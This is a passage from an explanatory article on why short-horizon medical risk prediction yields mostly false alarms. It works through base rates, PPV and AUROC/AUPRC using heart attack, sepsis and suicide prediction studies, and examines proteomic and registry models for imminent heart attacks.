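The table applies the formula to the 58-year-old, assuming a constant hazard. The last column gives the specificity needed for half the alarms to be correct, with sensitivity held at 80%.

| Prediction horizon | Base rate | PPV | False alarms per true alarm | Specificity needed for a PPV of 50% |
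|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 10% | 47% | 1.1 | 91.1% |
| One year | 1.05% | 7.8% | 12 | 99.2% |
| 30 days | 0.087% | 0.7% | 144 | 99.93% |
| Seven days | 0.020% | 0.16% | 619 | 99.984% |

The sensitivity and specificity of real tests vary with the time horizon. If the body gives a stronger signal in the last few days before an event, a test could discriminate better over a week than over a year, but it would have to do so far better to offset the lower base rate.

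Some false alarms are for patients who die after the prediction window ends, as Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) point out about psychiatric patients in *Suicide risk assessment*. If a patient dies three months after being labelled high-risk, the label counts as a mistake on a one-week horizon.

### How strong the signal would have to be

The positive likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity. In other words, it is how many times more often a test flags people who will have the event than people who won't. For the wristband it is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives a simpler version of the formula:

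$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The odds after an alarm are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. An alarm therefore raises the 58-year-old's risk for the week from about 1 in 4,950 to about 1 in 620. Without an alarm, it falls to about 1 in 22,300. A model that gave him those figures would be well calibrated, but even after an alarm he probably wouldn't have a heart attack that week.

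For half of all alarms to be correct, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 4,950. At 80% sensitivity, that requires a specificity of about 99.984%, or one false alarm a week for every 6,190 people who are not about to have a heart attack. Even if the model caught every heart attack, its specificity would still have to be about 99.98%. Under the bell-curve assumption, meeting this target at 80% sensitivity would require an AUROC of about 0.999.

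Few medical predictors are strong enough to turn a low risk into a high one. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculate that raising a 1% risk to 10%, 25% or 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 11, 33 or 99, respectively. They say researchers rarely observe ratios that large in any area of epidemiology.

The other half of their "double whammy" is the amount of data needed. Suppose half of a population has a risk factor that doubles the risk of an event, and the risk without it is 1%. A study needs more than 5,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. If only a tenth of the population has the risk factor, the study needs more than 14,000. The required size depends mainly on the number of events, so if the risk in the first example were 0.02% instead of 1%, the study would need something like 250,000 people. These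 figures are for one risk factor, and a model has to weigh many. Fanshawe and Fazel cite a study that examined 2,978 possible risk factors with only 222 suicide-related events to learn from.

A bigger database solves only the data problem. It also tends to hold broad facts such as age and diagnoses but lack the frequent measurements of individual patients that might show a change in the past few days.

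### A test repeated every week

A person who wears the wristband for ten years gets about 522 weekly predictions. With a specificity of 90%, someone who never has a heart attack in that time can expect about 52 false alarms.

How false alarms are spread across people depends on whether one week's result affects the next. If each week carried an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, only about 1 person in 240 would get through the first year without one, and nearly everyone would have between 38 and 66 in ten years. At the opposite extreme, the same tenth of the population would have a false alarm every week and everyone else would have none. Both cases average 52 false alarms per person over ten years and have the same weekly specificity.

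Real tests fall in between, because the causes of false alarms tend to persist. A man with an old scar on his heart, or a naturally fast pulse, has it every week. False positives in cancer screening also cluster in certain people. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, a study of repeated mammography, put the chance of at least one false positive over ten rounds at 45.2% for women with a history of a breast lump and 17.2% for women without one. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* reports that allowing for dependence between successive tests noticeably changes the estimated share of people who ever get a false positive.

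Clustering also rules out the obvious fix of waiting for several alarms before acting. Suppose the wristband takes four readings in a week and gives an alarm only if all four are positive. If the readings were independent, the likelihood ratios would multiply to 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 and PPV would rise to about 45%. Sensitivity would fall to 41%, which might be acceptable. But if the man's old scar causes the first positive reading, it will probably cause the other three as well, so his doctor learns little more from four readings than from one.

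Repeated false alarms can also change how people behave. *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* cites evidence that people who have had a false positive are less likely to return for later screening. Similarly, the wristband's owner might stop wearing it.

### AUROC and AUPRC when events are rare

The AUROC would not reflect any of this. It compares one case with one non-case at a time, so the number of non-cases per case, whether nine or 4,950, does not affect it.

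Suppose a model ranks 11 people by their risk of a heart attack, and the only one who will have a heart attack comes second. That person outranks nine of the other ten, so the AUROC is 0.9, and a doctor working down the list has to see two patients to find them. Now suppose the model ranks 1,001 people, and the only one who will have a heart attack comes 101st. That person outranks 900 of the other 1,000, so the AUROC is still 0.9, but the doctor has to see 101 patients to find them.

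The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does register the difference. As software usually calculates it, it is 0.5 for the first list and about 0.01 for the second. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two measures in a form that shows where the base rate comes in:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

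$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

In both formulas, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases, with the alarm threshold $t$ set at each case's score in turn. $\text{FPR}(t)$ is the share of non-cases who score above the threshold, and $F(t)$ is the share of all people who do. The first formula uses only $\text{FPR}(t)$. In the second, $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}(t)/F(t)$ is the share of alarms that are false, so the AUPRC is the average PPV over these thresholds.

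A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.09 is therefore no better than guessing if 9% of patients have the event, but far better if 0.02% do. Dividing the AUPRC by the base rate doesn't make the two cases comparable either. Because the AUPRC can't exceed 1, the highest possible ratio is about 11 in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

In *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026) found that the AUPRC fell more than the AUROC as the prediction horizon shortened. They fitted models to the records of about 1.65 million people in Maryland, counting suicides within periods ranging from one year to seven days after the patient's last recorded visit. In the insurance data, the AUROC fell from 0.962 at one year to 0.916 at seven days, and the AUPRC from 0.544 to 0.093. In the hospital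 data, the AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.939, and the AUPRC from 0.269 to 0.197.

AUPRC fell partly because the base rate was lower, with about a quarter as many suicides in the seven-day window as in the one-year window. The models also had fewer cases to learn from. Even the lower values overstate how well the models would perform in the general population, because the samples contained about one suicide for every 437 people, while the yearly rate in the general population is closer to one in 7,000.

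McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers for the common claim that the AUPRC is the better measure for rare events, and found that authors often make it without a citation or cite papers that don't support it. They object that correcting a mistake near the top of the ranking raises the AUPRC more than correcting the same mistake lower down. In a simulation with one group of patients at a 5% base rate and another at 1%, choosing models by AUPRC improved the ranking mainly in the 5% group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, the ranking in the 1% group got worse. Van Calster and colleagues add that the AUPRC has no clear interpretation and doesn't directly account for the people a model correctly doesn't flag.

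These are good reasons not to pick a model by its AUPRC. The most useful figures for judging how many alarms will be true are the PPV at the threshold staff will use and the base rate among the patients they will use the model on.

### Sepsis in children's emergency departments

A recent model for sepsis in children has almost the same AUROC as the imaginary wristband. Alpern, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, used data from more than 2.3 million emergency visits by children at five American health systems. The model takes information from the first four hours of a visit, such as vital signs, the nurse's urgency rating and the child's other illnesses, and estimates the risk of sepsis within 48 hours of arrival. The researchers left out children who had sepsis in those first four hours. They trained the model on visits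 from 2016 to early 2020 and tested it on 719,298 visits from 2021 and 2022.

The better of the two models in a study by PECARN, the paediatric emergency research network, had an AUROC of 0.936 in the test, where 0.37% of visits led to sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 90% of cases, specificity was 80.7%, and about one in 59 alerts was for a child who went on to develop sepsis, a PPV of about 1.7%.

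Roughly 2,660 of the test visits led to sepsis. The model would have flagged about 2,400 of them, along with some 138,000 visits that did not lead to sepsis. The highest likelihood ratio that Alpern and colleagues report for sepsis is 6.18, which gives a PPV of about 2.2% at this base rate. A PPV of 10% would require a likelihood ratio of 30.

The result is still impressive because these children did not yet meet the definition of sepsis. PECARN suggests using the model to choose which children staff should reassess, and advises against using it to trigger treatment automatically. Elizabeth Alpern, the lead author, told Don't Forget the Bubbles' *Using machine learning to predict sepsis in kids* that the next steps include refining the thresholds and improving the predictive value.

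An emergency department is also a favourable place to predict acute events, because the base rate is higher there. The children's 48-hour risk was about 18 times the 58-year-old's risk of a heart attack over a whole week.

### Suicide risk over shorter and shorter periods

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The average AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.93 depending on the outcome and study type, and the average likelihood ratio ranged from 6.5 to 9.9. With one-year base rates of 0.7% for suicide and 2.1% for hospital-treated self-harm, the PPVs were 6% for suicide and 16 to 17% for self-harm. The reviewers judged only three of the studies to be at low risk of bias.

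Some individual studies report far higher PPVs, often because their base rates are high. In one, the researchers chose a sample of 600 children in which 47% had been treated for self-harm. The model had a likelihood ratio of 10.4 and a PPV of 90%. At a base rate of 2.1%, the same likelihood ratio would give a PPV of about 18%.

Even the pooled figures are higher than they would be over shorter periods, because the reviewers used the longest horizon when a study reported several, knowing that it would give the highest PPV. They give the example of patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, of whom 6.5% harm themselves within a year and 2.1% within four weeks. A model with a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what the review found, would have a PPV of 58% over the year and 30% over the four weeks.

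Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025) measured this effect directly in *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*. They used records of about 414,000 discharges from US veterans' psychiatric units and flagged the 5% with the highest predicted risk at each horizon. The base rates in the table below are calculated from the other two columns.

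| Days after discharge | Base rate | Share of suicides in the flagged 5% | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.023% | 41% | 0.19% |
| 30 | 0.053% | 37% | 0.39% |
| 90 | 0.12% | 34% | 0.82% |
| 180 | 0.18% | 45% | 1.63% |

At every horizon, the flagged patients were seven to nine times as likely to die by suicide as the average patient. The model was about as good at seven days as at 180, and PPV fell nearly ninefold because the base rate fell eightfold. The seven-day figures are also very close to the wristband's, which were a base rate of 0.020% and a PPV of 0.16%.

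(Yang and colleagues give an AUROC of only 0.64 at 180 days, which can't be right if their other figures are. They report that the top 20% of scores contained 91% of the suicides, and that alone implies an AUROC of at least 0.73. The PPVs do agree with the sensitivities and death rates, so they seem the safer figures.)

The base rate fell by a smaller factor than the horizon did, because risk is highest just after discharge. A calculation by Teismann and colleagues, which combined published suicide rates after discharge with a fixed sensitivity of 56% and specificity of 79%, shows the same pattern. PPV was 1.28% over a year, 0.15% over the first week and about 0.02% over a single day. Shortening the horizon from a year to a week cut PPV by a factor of about nine, compared with nearly 50 for the 58-year-old, whose hazard is flat.

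An earlier study of veterans suggests that PPV can make short horizons look worse than they are. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Kessler, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reported an AUROC of 0.74 over twelve months and 0.79 to 0.82 over horizons from one week to six months, so the ranking was better at the shorter horizons. The study was meant to help choose patients for intensive case management, in which staff contact patients frequently after discharge. Because a patient flagged for one week needs only a week of case management, the study also reported suicides per year of case management. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, this rate was 3.8% for the one-week horizon and 1.2% for twelve months.

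That argument holds when the response lasts only as long as the prediction horizon, as with daily phone calls, but not when each alarm triggers a response with a fixed cost, such as an ambulance or an invasive heart test.

### Using the model only on people at high risk

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, object to dismissing models because of a low PPV. They argue that PPV depends on the threshold, and that even a value below 1% can be worth acting on if the response is inexpensive. They add that models may be more useful in groups where the event is more common. Their argument is arithmetically sound, since a low base rate doesn't prevent a useful PPV if the likelihood ratio is high enough, or if doctors use the model only where the base rate is higher.

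There is little evidence for a strong enough signal. One suicide study in the review by Spittal and colleagues had a likelihood ratio of 854 and a PPV of 13.9% over 90 days. But two other studies of very similar American outpatients had likelihood ratios of 11 and 13 and PPVs of 0.3% over the same period. A result so different from those of similar studies more likely reflects how the researchers tested the model than a signal that other researchers missed.

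Choosing the right group, or enrichment, is more promising. Kessler and colleagues note that about 1% of patients in the veterans' health system enter hospital for a psychiatric disorder each year, and that this 1% accounts for nearly 12% of the system's suicides over the following twelve months. Suppose heart attacks were equally concentrated, so that among the million people with the wristband, the riskiest 1% had 12% of the heart attacks. Suppose also that the riskiest 10% had 40% of them. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, one week would look like this:

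| Who wears the wristband | Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | PPV | Heart attacks missed, of 202 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 0.020% | 162 | 99,980 | 0.16% | 40 |
| Riskiest 100,000 | 0.081% | 65 | 9,992 | 0.64% | 137 |
| Riskiest 10,000 | 0.24% | 19 | 998 | 1.9% | 183 |

Restricting the wristband to the riskiest 1% makes an alarm twelve times as likely to be true and removes 99% of the false alarms. It also means missing 183 of the 202 heart attacks, nearly all in people who never wore the wristband.

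Selecting only a few people within the high-risk group misses still more suicides. In the study by Kessler and colleagues, the top 5% of scores contained between 22% and 32% of the suicides after discharge, depending on the horizon. Discharged patients account for about 12% of suicides in the whole system, so a programme for the top 5% would reach at most about 4% of all suicides in the system.

Using a model in a high-risk group doesn't guarantee a high PPV either. In *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) tested a one-year model on 16,387 people, 139 of whom died by suicide. At a 1% cut-off, the model flagged 77 of the 139 and had a PPV of 2%.

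Short forecasts begin to look more useful when the base rate is several per cent. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* describes a model for young people with depression, about 5% of whom attempted suicide within the forecast period. Among the tenth with the highest scores, 20% did, compared with 3.6% of the rest. But about three in five attempts came from the lower-scoring group, and there were so few attempts overall that the true ratio between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 22.

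Half of the wristband's alarms would be correct only if its wearers had a weekly heart attack risk of 1 in 9, or 550 times the 58-year-old's. Age, cholesterol and blood pressure can't identify a group at such high risk. Identifying one would require a sign that a heart attack is already developing.

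## What warning does a heart attack give, and can models find it?

The disease behind a heart attack develops over decades, but the final blockage can form in minutes. Cholesterol-carrying particles lodge in the wall of a coronary artery, where immune cells swallow them, die and leave a soft fatty core. A cap of scar tissue grows over the core. If the cap becomes thin and inflamed, it can tear (rupture) and expose the core to blood, which then clots. In a smaller number of heart attacks, the cap stays whole but loses its smooth lining (erosion), and a clot forms on the bare patch. If the clot blocks the artery, the heart muscle beyond it begins to die within about half an hour.

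Forecasting a heart attack in the coming week requires a sign of the last, fast part of this process. Even a test that detected plaque ruptures perfectly would give mostly false alarms, because most ruptures cause no symptoms. In those cases, the clot stays small, blood keeps flowing and the plaque heals, leaving a layer of scar that pathologists can see after death.

Looking for plaques that are about to rupture has the same problem. In PROSPECT, a 2011 study, Gregg Stone and colleagues passed an ultrasound probe into the coronary arteries of 697 patients who had just had a heart attack or a similar emergency, then followed them for a median of 3.4 years. Of the plaques with a thin cap over a fatty core, 4.9% caused a further cardiac event within three years. Of those that were also large and left only a narrow channel for blood, 18.2% did. Most of these events were hospital readmissions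 for worsening chest pain, not heart attacks. Even for these most dangerous-looking plaques, in people who were already heart patients, 18.2% over three years works out to about 1 in 780 per week if the weekly risk is constant.

Symptoms often come too late to help, as they did for most of the Mount Sinai patients.

### Infections, exertion, anger and grief

Some heart attacks happen soon after an event that seems to have triggered them. To test whether a quarrel or a run is a trigger, researchers often use a case-crossover design, which compares what a patient was doing just before the heart attack with what the same patient usually does. According to *The case-crossover design via penalized regression*, the design is attractive mainly because a person's fixed traits, known or unknown, can't distort the comparison.

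Suppose 100 men who have had heart attacks each do three hours of heavy exercise a week, which leaves 165 hours without it. If exercise had no effect, about two of the 100 attacks would come in the hour after exercise. If five did, there were 5/3 attacks per weekly hour of exercise and 95/165 per weekly hour without it, so exercise raised the rate to about 2.9 times what it was otherwise. Age and cholesterol can't explain the difference, because each man's are the same in both sets of hours.

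A weak point of studies of heart attack triggers is their reliance on patients' memory. *Immediate risk of myocardial infarction following physical exertion, tea, and coffee*, a study in Thailand, asked patients when they had last been exposed to each possible trigger and how often they had usually been exposed over the past year. Someone who has just had a heart attack may remember an argument that came before it better than earlier arguments that had no heart attack after them.

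The largest of these studies, *Physical Activity and Anger or Emotional Upset as Triggers* (2016), covered 12,461 first heart attacks in 52 countries. Smyth, O'Donnell and colleagues found that 13.6% of the patients had exerted themselves in the hour before their symptoms began, and 14.4% had been angry or upset. The odds ratio for exertion was 2.31, according to MDedge's *Physical Activity or Anger as Triggers for Acute MI*. If exertion itself multiplies the risk by 2.31, then 57% (1.31/2.31) of the attacks that followed it would not otherwise have happened in that hour. Those attacks make up 7.7% of all the heart attacks in the study.

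Grief has a larger effect. Harvard School of Public Health's *Recent bereavement greatly increases heart attack risk* describes a study in which the risk was 21 times higher on the first day after the death of someone close and six times higher over the first week. But few heart attacks follow a death so closely. HCPLive's *Grief Linked to Increased Heart Attack Risk* reports that 270 of the study's 1,985 patients had lost someone in the previous six months, and only 19 within the last day.

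Influenza is easier to study because laboratories record the date of a positive test, so researchers don't have to rely on patients' memories. A Canadian team led by Kwong (2018) found 364 hospital admissions for heart attack within a year before or after a positive influenza test. Like a case-crossover study, theirs compared rates within the same people, but it also used the time after the infection. Twenty admissions came in the first seven days after the test and 344 in the other 103 weeks, or 3.3 per week. The rate in the first seven days was 6.05 times the rate in the other weeks (95% confidence interval 3.86 to 9.50). The researchers found no increase after day seven.

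Later work supports a rise of roughly this size. *The association between influenza infection and acute myocardial infarction* pooled several such studies and put the ratio at 6.77 for the first week. *Influenza vaccination attenuates acute myocardial infarction and stroke risk following influenza infection* (Croci, Young and colleagues, 2026) found a ratio of 4.7 for first heart attacks in Denmark. The researchers excluded the two weeks before each test because the first symptoms of heart trouble might have prompted the test.

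The effect may not be specific to influenza. When the researchers repeated the analysis for heart attacks and strokes together, using the gut infection *Campylobacter* in place of influenza, the ratio was 3.2, compared with 3.5 for influenza. Perhaps any acute infection can trigger an attack, or perhaps part of the rise comes from doctors testing people who are already seriously ill.

The table applies these ratios to the 58-year-old with a ten-year risk of 10%, assuming that they hold for him.

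| Trigger | Period | Usual risk | Risk after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical exertion | One hour | 1 in 832,000 | 1 in 360,000 |
| Death of someone close | One day | 1 in 34,700 | 1 in 1,650 |
| Death of someone close | Seven days | 1 in 4,950 | 1 in 825 |
| Influenza | Seven days | 1 in 4,950 | 1 in 820 |

A sixfold rise takes his weekly risk from 0.020% to about 0.12%. The Canadian data give a similar figure directly. Of 19,045 confirmed infections in adults aged 35 or over, 20 were followed within a week by one of the heart attacks that Kwong's team counted, which is about 1 in 950, or 0.105%.

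Triggers also account for too few events to make a useful alarm. During the Danish study period, the country had 202,785 first admissions for heart attack or stroke, only 53 of them in the week after a positive influenza test. An alarm based on those tests would have caught about one event in 3,800. Most people with influenza never have a laboratory test, so wider testing would catch more events, but it would also multiply the false alarms.

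A trigger can still be worth preventing. In the Danish study, vaccinated people who caught influenza had a ratio of 2.4 for heart attack and stroke combined, compared with 4.7 for unvaccinated people who caught it. Doctors can offer the vaccine to everyone at risk without knowing whose heart attack it will prevent.

### Blood taken in the last six months

If a plaque becomes unstable over weeks or months, it might leave traces in the blood. Gustafsson, Lampa and colleagues looked for these traces in the MIMI project, reported in *Markers of imminent myocardial infarction* (2024). They had some reason for hope, because earlier research suggested that the narrowing responsible for a heart attack gets worse in the last few months before it.

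Six European population studies had frozen blood from 169,053 people with no history of cardiovascular disease. Of these, 420 had a first heart attack within six months of giving blood. The researchers analysed samples from all 420 and from 1,598 others, drawn at random within groups defined by sex, age and study centre. They weighted the results to represent all 169,053 people, so they didn't have to analyse every sample.

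The researchers measured 817 proteins and 1,025 metabolites (small molecules such as sugars and amino acids) in each sample. They looked for links with heart attack in three of the population studies and checked them in the other three. The links held up for 48 proteins, 43 metabolites, age, sex and systolic blood pressure.

Most of those links were weak once the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The link that held up best was with BNP, a hormone that heart muscle releases under strain. Each doubling of BNP raised the hazard by 33% in the first three studies and 40% in the others, but both results were borderline. When the researchers divided the whole sample at random 100 times, the BNP result held up in 22 divisions and the result for the next-best protein in five.

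They also built a six-month prediction model from facts a doctor would usually have, including age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, and compared it with SCORE2, a European ten-year risk score. They rescaled SCORE2 to six months, which changes the size of its predictions but hardly affects how it ranks people.

| Where tested | C-index of the six-month model | C-index of SCORE2 |
|---|---|---|
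| MIMI | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| UK Biobank | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The six-month model somewhat overestimated risk in UK Biobank, and SCORE2 overestimated it in both groups. None of the 1,842 blood measurements improved the predictions. One statistical method, which discards inputs that don't help, kept between 0 and 128 of them, depending on how the researchers resampled the patients. Sundström reports a C-index of 0.79 with BNP added and 0.78 without it in *Hitta hotande hjärtinfarkter (MIMI)*, the project's final report to its funder.

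The six-month model has a C-index of 0.78, but SCORE2, which was built to predict ten-year risk, does almost as well. The six-month model seems to find the same people as SCORE2, those whose risk is high this month and will still be high next year, and it adds little information about when a heart attack will happen. Much of its success must come from age and sex, because the people who had heart attacks were 64 years old on average and 64% were men, while the full group averaged 52.5 years and was 43% male.

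Even the people the model ranks highest also have a low absolute risk. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the wristband example, the 10% of people with the highest scores would have about 42% of the heart attacks. Only about 1% of them would have one within six months, or about 1 in 2,500 in any given week.

To test whether blood shows that a heart attack is near, researchers would need to compare samples taken shortly before a heart attack with samples from similar people whose heart attacks were years away. Gustafsson and colleagues compared imminent cases with the general population, where most people are at low risk at any time. When they repeated the analysis using only the 185 heart attacks in the first three months, the associations were much the same. If a signal grew steadily as the attack approached, the associations should have been stronger in those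 cases.

Sundström's team came closer to the right comparison by setting the MIMI results beside those from 852 Swedish men who gave blood at 70. Of these men, 125 had a heart attack during more than 20 years of follow-up. Eleven proteins predicted imminent heart attacks and 52 predicted later ones, but only two proteins predicted both. Sundström concludes that imminent and later heart attacks probably involve partly different processes.

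That is possible, but the lists are weak evidence for it. One study covered men and women in several countries, and the other covered men of a single age in one Swedish city. Both had few heart attacks relative to the number of proteins tested, so a protein could easily reach significance in one and narrowly miss it in the other, even if it behaves the same way in both.

The study may have missed a real signal. The samples had been frozen for years, so it could not detect proteins that break down in storage. The laboratory methods were less precise than hospital tests for substances such as troponin, which leaks from damaged heart muscle. Most importantly, few of the samples came from the last days before an attack. According to the supplement to *Markers of imminent myocardial infarction* (2024), the heart attacks were spread evenly over the six months after sampling, so only about 16 of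 the 420 occurred in the first week. A protein that rises three days before a rupture would therefore have been very hard to detect.

The team planned to test the model on ordinary patients. If that went well, they would run a randomised trial to see whether people keep taking preventive drugs more consistently when told their six-month risk instead of their ten-year risk. As of March 2026, the project's web page, Uppsala University's *Markers of Imminent Myocardial Infarction (MIMI)*, listed neither the test nor the trial.

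Other groups have kept looking for useful proteins, mostly to predict risk over long horizons. *Clinical subgroup-stratified plasma proteomic signatures improve risk prediction for myocardial infarction* adds proteins to SCORE2 but tests the result only within UK Biobank. *Proteomic Signatures of High-Risk Coronary Plaque Features and Incident Events* starts with proteins linked to dangerous-looking plaque. Adding them to a clinical model raised the AUROC for existing coronary disease from 0.865 to 0.873.

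*Identification of a plasma proteomic signature associated with sudden cardiac death risk*, another UK Biobank study, is slightly more encouraging. Its protein signature ranked people by risk considerably better than clinical risk factors did, and its link with sudden death weakened as time passed after the blood sample. The proteins may therefore contain some information about the near future. But any measurement becomes less relevant as it ages, and the link weakened over years of follow-up, so the result is little evidence that the proteins can predict sudden death in a particular week.

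### Fresh measurements or more events

The MIMI result raises the question of which horizon suits a heart attack model best. *The Impact of Time Horizon on Classification Accuracy* (Simon, Mandair and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 horizons on the same people. It used data from the Cardiovascular Health Study, which enrolled Americans aged 65 or over in 1989 and 1990. Excluding people with a previous heart attack left 4,190 participants, each with 61 measurements from a single clinic visit. They had 813 heart attacks over the following 10,000 days.

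The researchers trained five types of machine-learning model to predict a heart attack within 500 days, 1,000 days and so on up to 10,000. The best was a form of logistic regression that drops unhelpful inputs. Its AUROC peaked at 0.71 at 1,500 days, or about four years. The AUPRC was higher at longer horizons, as expected, because the base rate rises with the horizon.

The researchers had predicted that models would perform best at intermediate horizons. Recent measurements should be more closely related to the outcome, but a short horizon includes few events to learn from. Lengthening the horizon adds events, but the measurements become out of date.

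The researchers' comparison with an older model suggests that much of the weakness at short horizons came from having too few heart attacks to learn from. The best machine-learning model beat the Framingham equations at every horizon except 500 days, where the Framingham equations did better. Those equations were developed in another study, so they didn't depend on the few early heart attacks in this one. If the 813 heart attacks were spread evenly, only about 41 came in the first 500 days. The researchers held back a fifth of participants for testing, which would leave about 33 of those heart attacks for training and eight for the test. Results varied so much with the choice of test group that the researchers repeated everything 50 times and averaged the results.

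The peak at four years in the Cardiovascular Health Study analysis probably reflects the study's size more than the biology of heart attacks. Zhu and colleagues, with 1.7 million patients, found that models ranked patients by risk best at the shortest horizons and got steadily worse at longer ones. The Cardiovascular Health Study models also didn't account for people whose follow-up ended early, which is a problem for the long-horizon results. Participants were 73 on average, and many would have died of something else over 27 years. The shortest horizon was 500 days, so the study doesn't show how any of the models would perform over a week.

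### A six-month model from Colombia

More data should help at short horizons, and a recent Colombian model had far more. *A next-generation prediction risk model for acute myocardial infarction* (Amorocho-Morales, Parra Guevara and colleagues, 2026) used records of 382,589 adults with at least one cardiovascular risk factor, 15,511 of whom had a heart attack. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.869 for a model that sorts patients by risk. For a second model, which uses the timing of events, it reports C-indexes of 0.836 at six months and 0.846 at twelve. Two of the five authors are co-founders and shareholders of CorpusAI, which developed the algorithm.

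Most of the inputs are familiar, such as age, body mass index, LDL cholesterol, diabetes, hypertension, smoking, and kidney and lung disease. The researchers added measures of mobility and social vulnerability, and a combined score built from yes-or-no facts such as earlier heart procedures and gaps in medical follow-up. The outcome is any heart attack recorded in the registry's coded fields. Nobody reviewed the cases, and the codes don't separate the main types of heart attack.

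About 4% of patients in the registry had a heart attack, but in the group used to test the first model, 4,490 of 8,980 did, exactly half. The researchers must have balanced the group or used data that was already balanced. If non-cases were chosen at random, balancing doesn't affect the AUROC, but it makes the other headline figures look much better than they would in a clinic.

For example, the paper reports a positive predictive value (PPV) of 77%, but at a 4% base rate, the same sensitivity (81.2%) and specificity (75.7%) give a PPV of about 12%. The near-perfect match between predicted and observed heart attacks (4,499 and 4,490) has the same limitation, because it shows that the model was calibrated for a population in which half the people have heart attacks. A separate table implies, without explanation, a different sensitivity (86.9%) and specificity (68.3%) at what is supposed to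 be the same threshold.

Some patients may also appear in the data more than once. The methods describe the test group as a quarter of the data, and four times 4,490 is 17,960, which is more than the number of patients who had a heart attack. If the same person was in both the training and test data, the AUROC would be too high.

The second model was tested at more realistic event rates, but its calibration was worse. Its intercept at six months was −0.72, which on the usual definition means that the predicted odds were about twice the observed odds. The researchers also report C-indexes of 0.983 at five years and 0.993 at ten, although nobody in the data was followed for more than 584 days. They warn against treating these figures as real accuracy, and suggest that patients at higher risk visit more often, so the model may partly be detecting visits. The same effect could also raise the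 six- and twelve-month figures.

The researchers tested the first model on 5,602 people from another insurer, described as a general population with a median age of 63. Of these, 1,370 (24.5%) had a heart attack. No general population has a rate that high over a year, and even the 58-year-old's one-year risk is only about 1%. Either the group was very unusual or the outcome included something other than new heart attacks.

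| Predicted probability | People | Heart attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 361 | 197 | 54.6% |
| 25% to 75% | 2,539 | 967 | 38.1% |
| Below 25% | 2,702 | 567 | 21.0% |

The heart attacks in the three bands add up to 1,731, not 1,370. Amorocho-Morales and colleagues put this down to minor differences in timing and definitions, but 361 extra heart attacks is a large discrepancy. It matters for their conclusion because the model predicted 1,736, which is either almost exactly right or 27% too high, depending on which total is correct.

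Risk rises with each band, but someone in the lowest band still had a one in five chance of a heart attack. The bands alone give an AUROC of only 0.62. Perfect ranking within each band would have raised it to at most 0.83, so the model did worse here than in the original test, where its AUROC was 0.869.

The researchers' model agrees only moderately with the Framingham categories and weakly with another ten-year score. They argue that this is because it picks up near-term changes, such as worsening diabetes, but the disagreement could also come from error in the new model. Testing a ten-year score on the same patients over the same six months, as the MIMI team did, would help show which explanation is right. The paper cites an AUROC of 0.65 for Framingham in Colombia, but that figure comes from a different study.

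### Ten million blood samples

To find warning signs that appear in the week before a heart attack, a study would need blood samples from that week. In MIMI, 420 of 169,053 people had a heart attack within six months, or about one person in 10,500 per week. At that rate, researchers would have to take blood from about 10 million people to get 1,000 samples that were followed by a heart attack within a week. A ten-year study of people like the 58-year-old would need 10,000 participants to record 1,000 heart attacks.

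At MIMI's rate, about 48 of UK Biobank's roughly half a million volunteers would have had a first heart attack in the week after giving blood. The true number is probably lower because the volunteers are healthier than average. Taking blood from 200,000 people every week for a year would capture about 1,000 heart attacks, but it would require more than 10 million samples.

Collecting the blood would be harder than analysing it. With MIMI's design, a laboratory could freeze all 10 million samples and test only the 1,000 from people who later had heart attacks, plus perhaps 4,000 others. But researchers would still have to persuade 10 million healthy people to give blood. Recruiting only people at the 58-year-old's level of risk would halve that number. Recruiting heart patients would reduce it further, but a warning sign found in them might not appear before a first heart attack.

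Existing medical records are large, but they rarely contain a measurement from the days just before a heart attack. If a warning sign appears three days before the attack and a patient has one blood test a year, the chance that a test falls within those three days is about 1 in 120. Continuous monitoring would cover those days, but only for signals that a monitor can measure.

Dates are also a problem, because an error of three days can move an event into or out of a seven-day window. Influenza studies usually have the date of the test, not the date the illness began. When Croci and colleagues moved the assumed start of the illness back by three days, their ratio for heart attack and stroke together fell from 3.5 to 2.5. Diagnoses can also be wrong. In an earlier check of the hospital codes that the Canadian team used, 11% of the recorded heart attacks weren't heart attacks.

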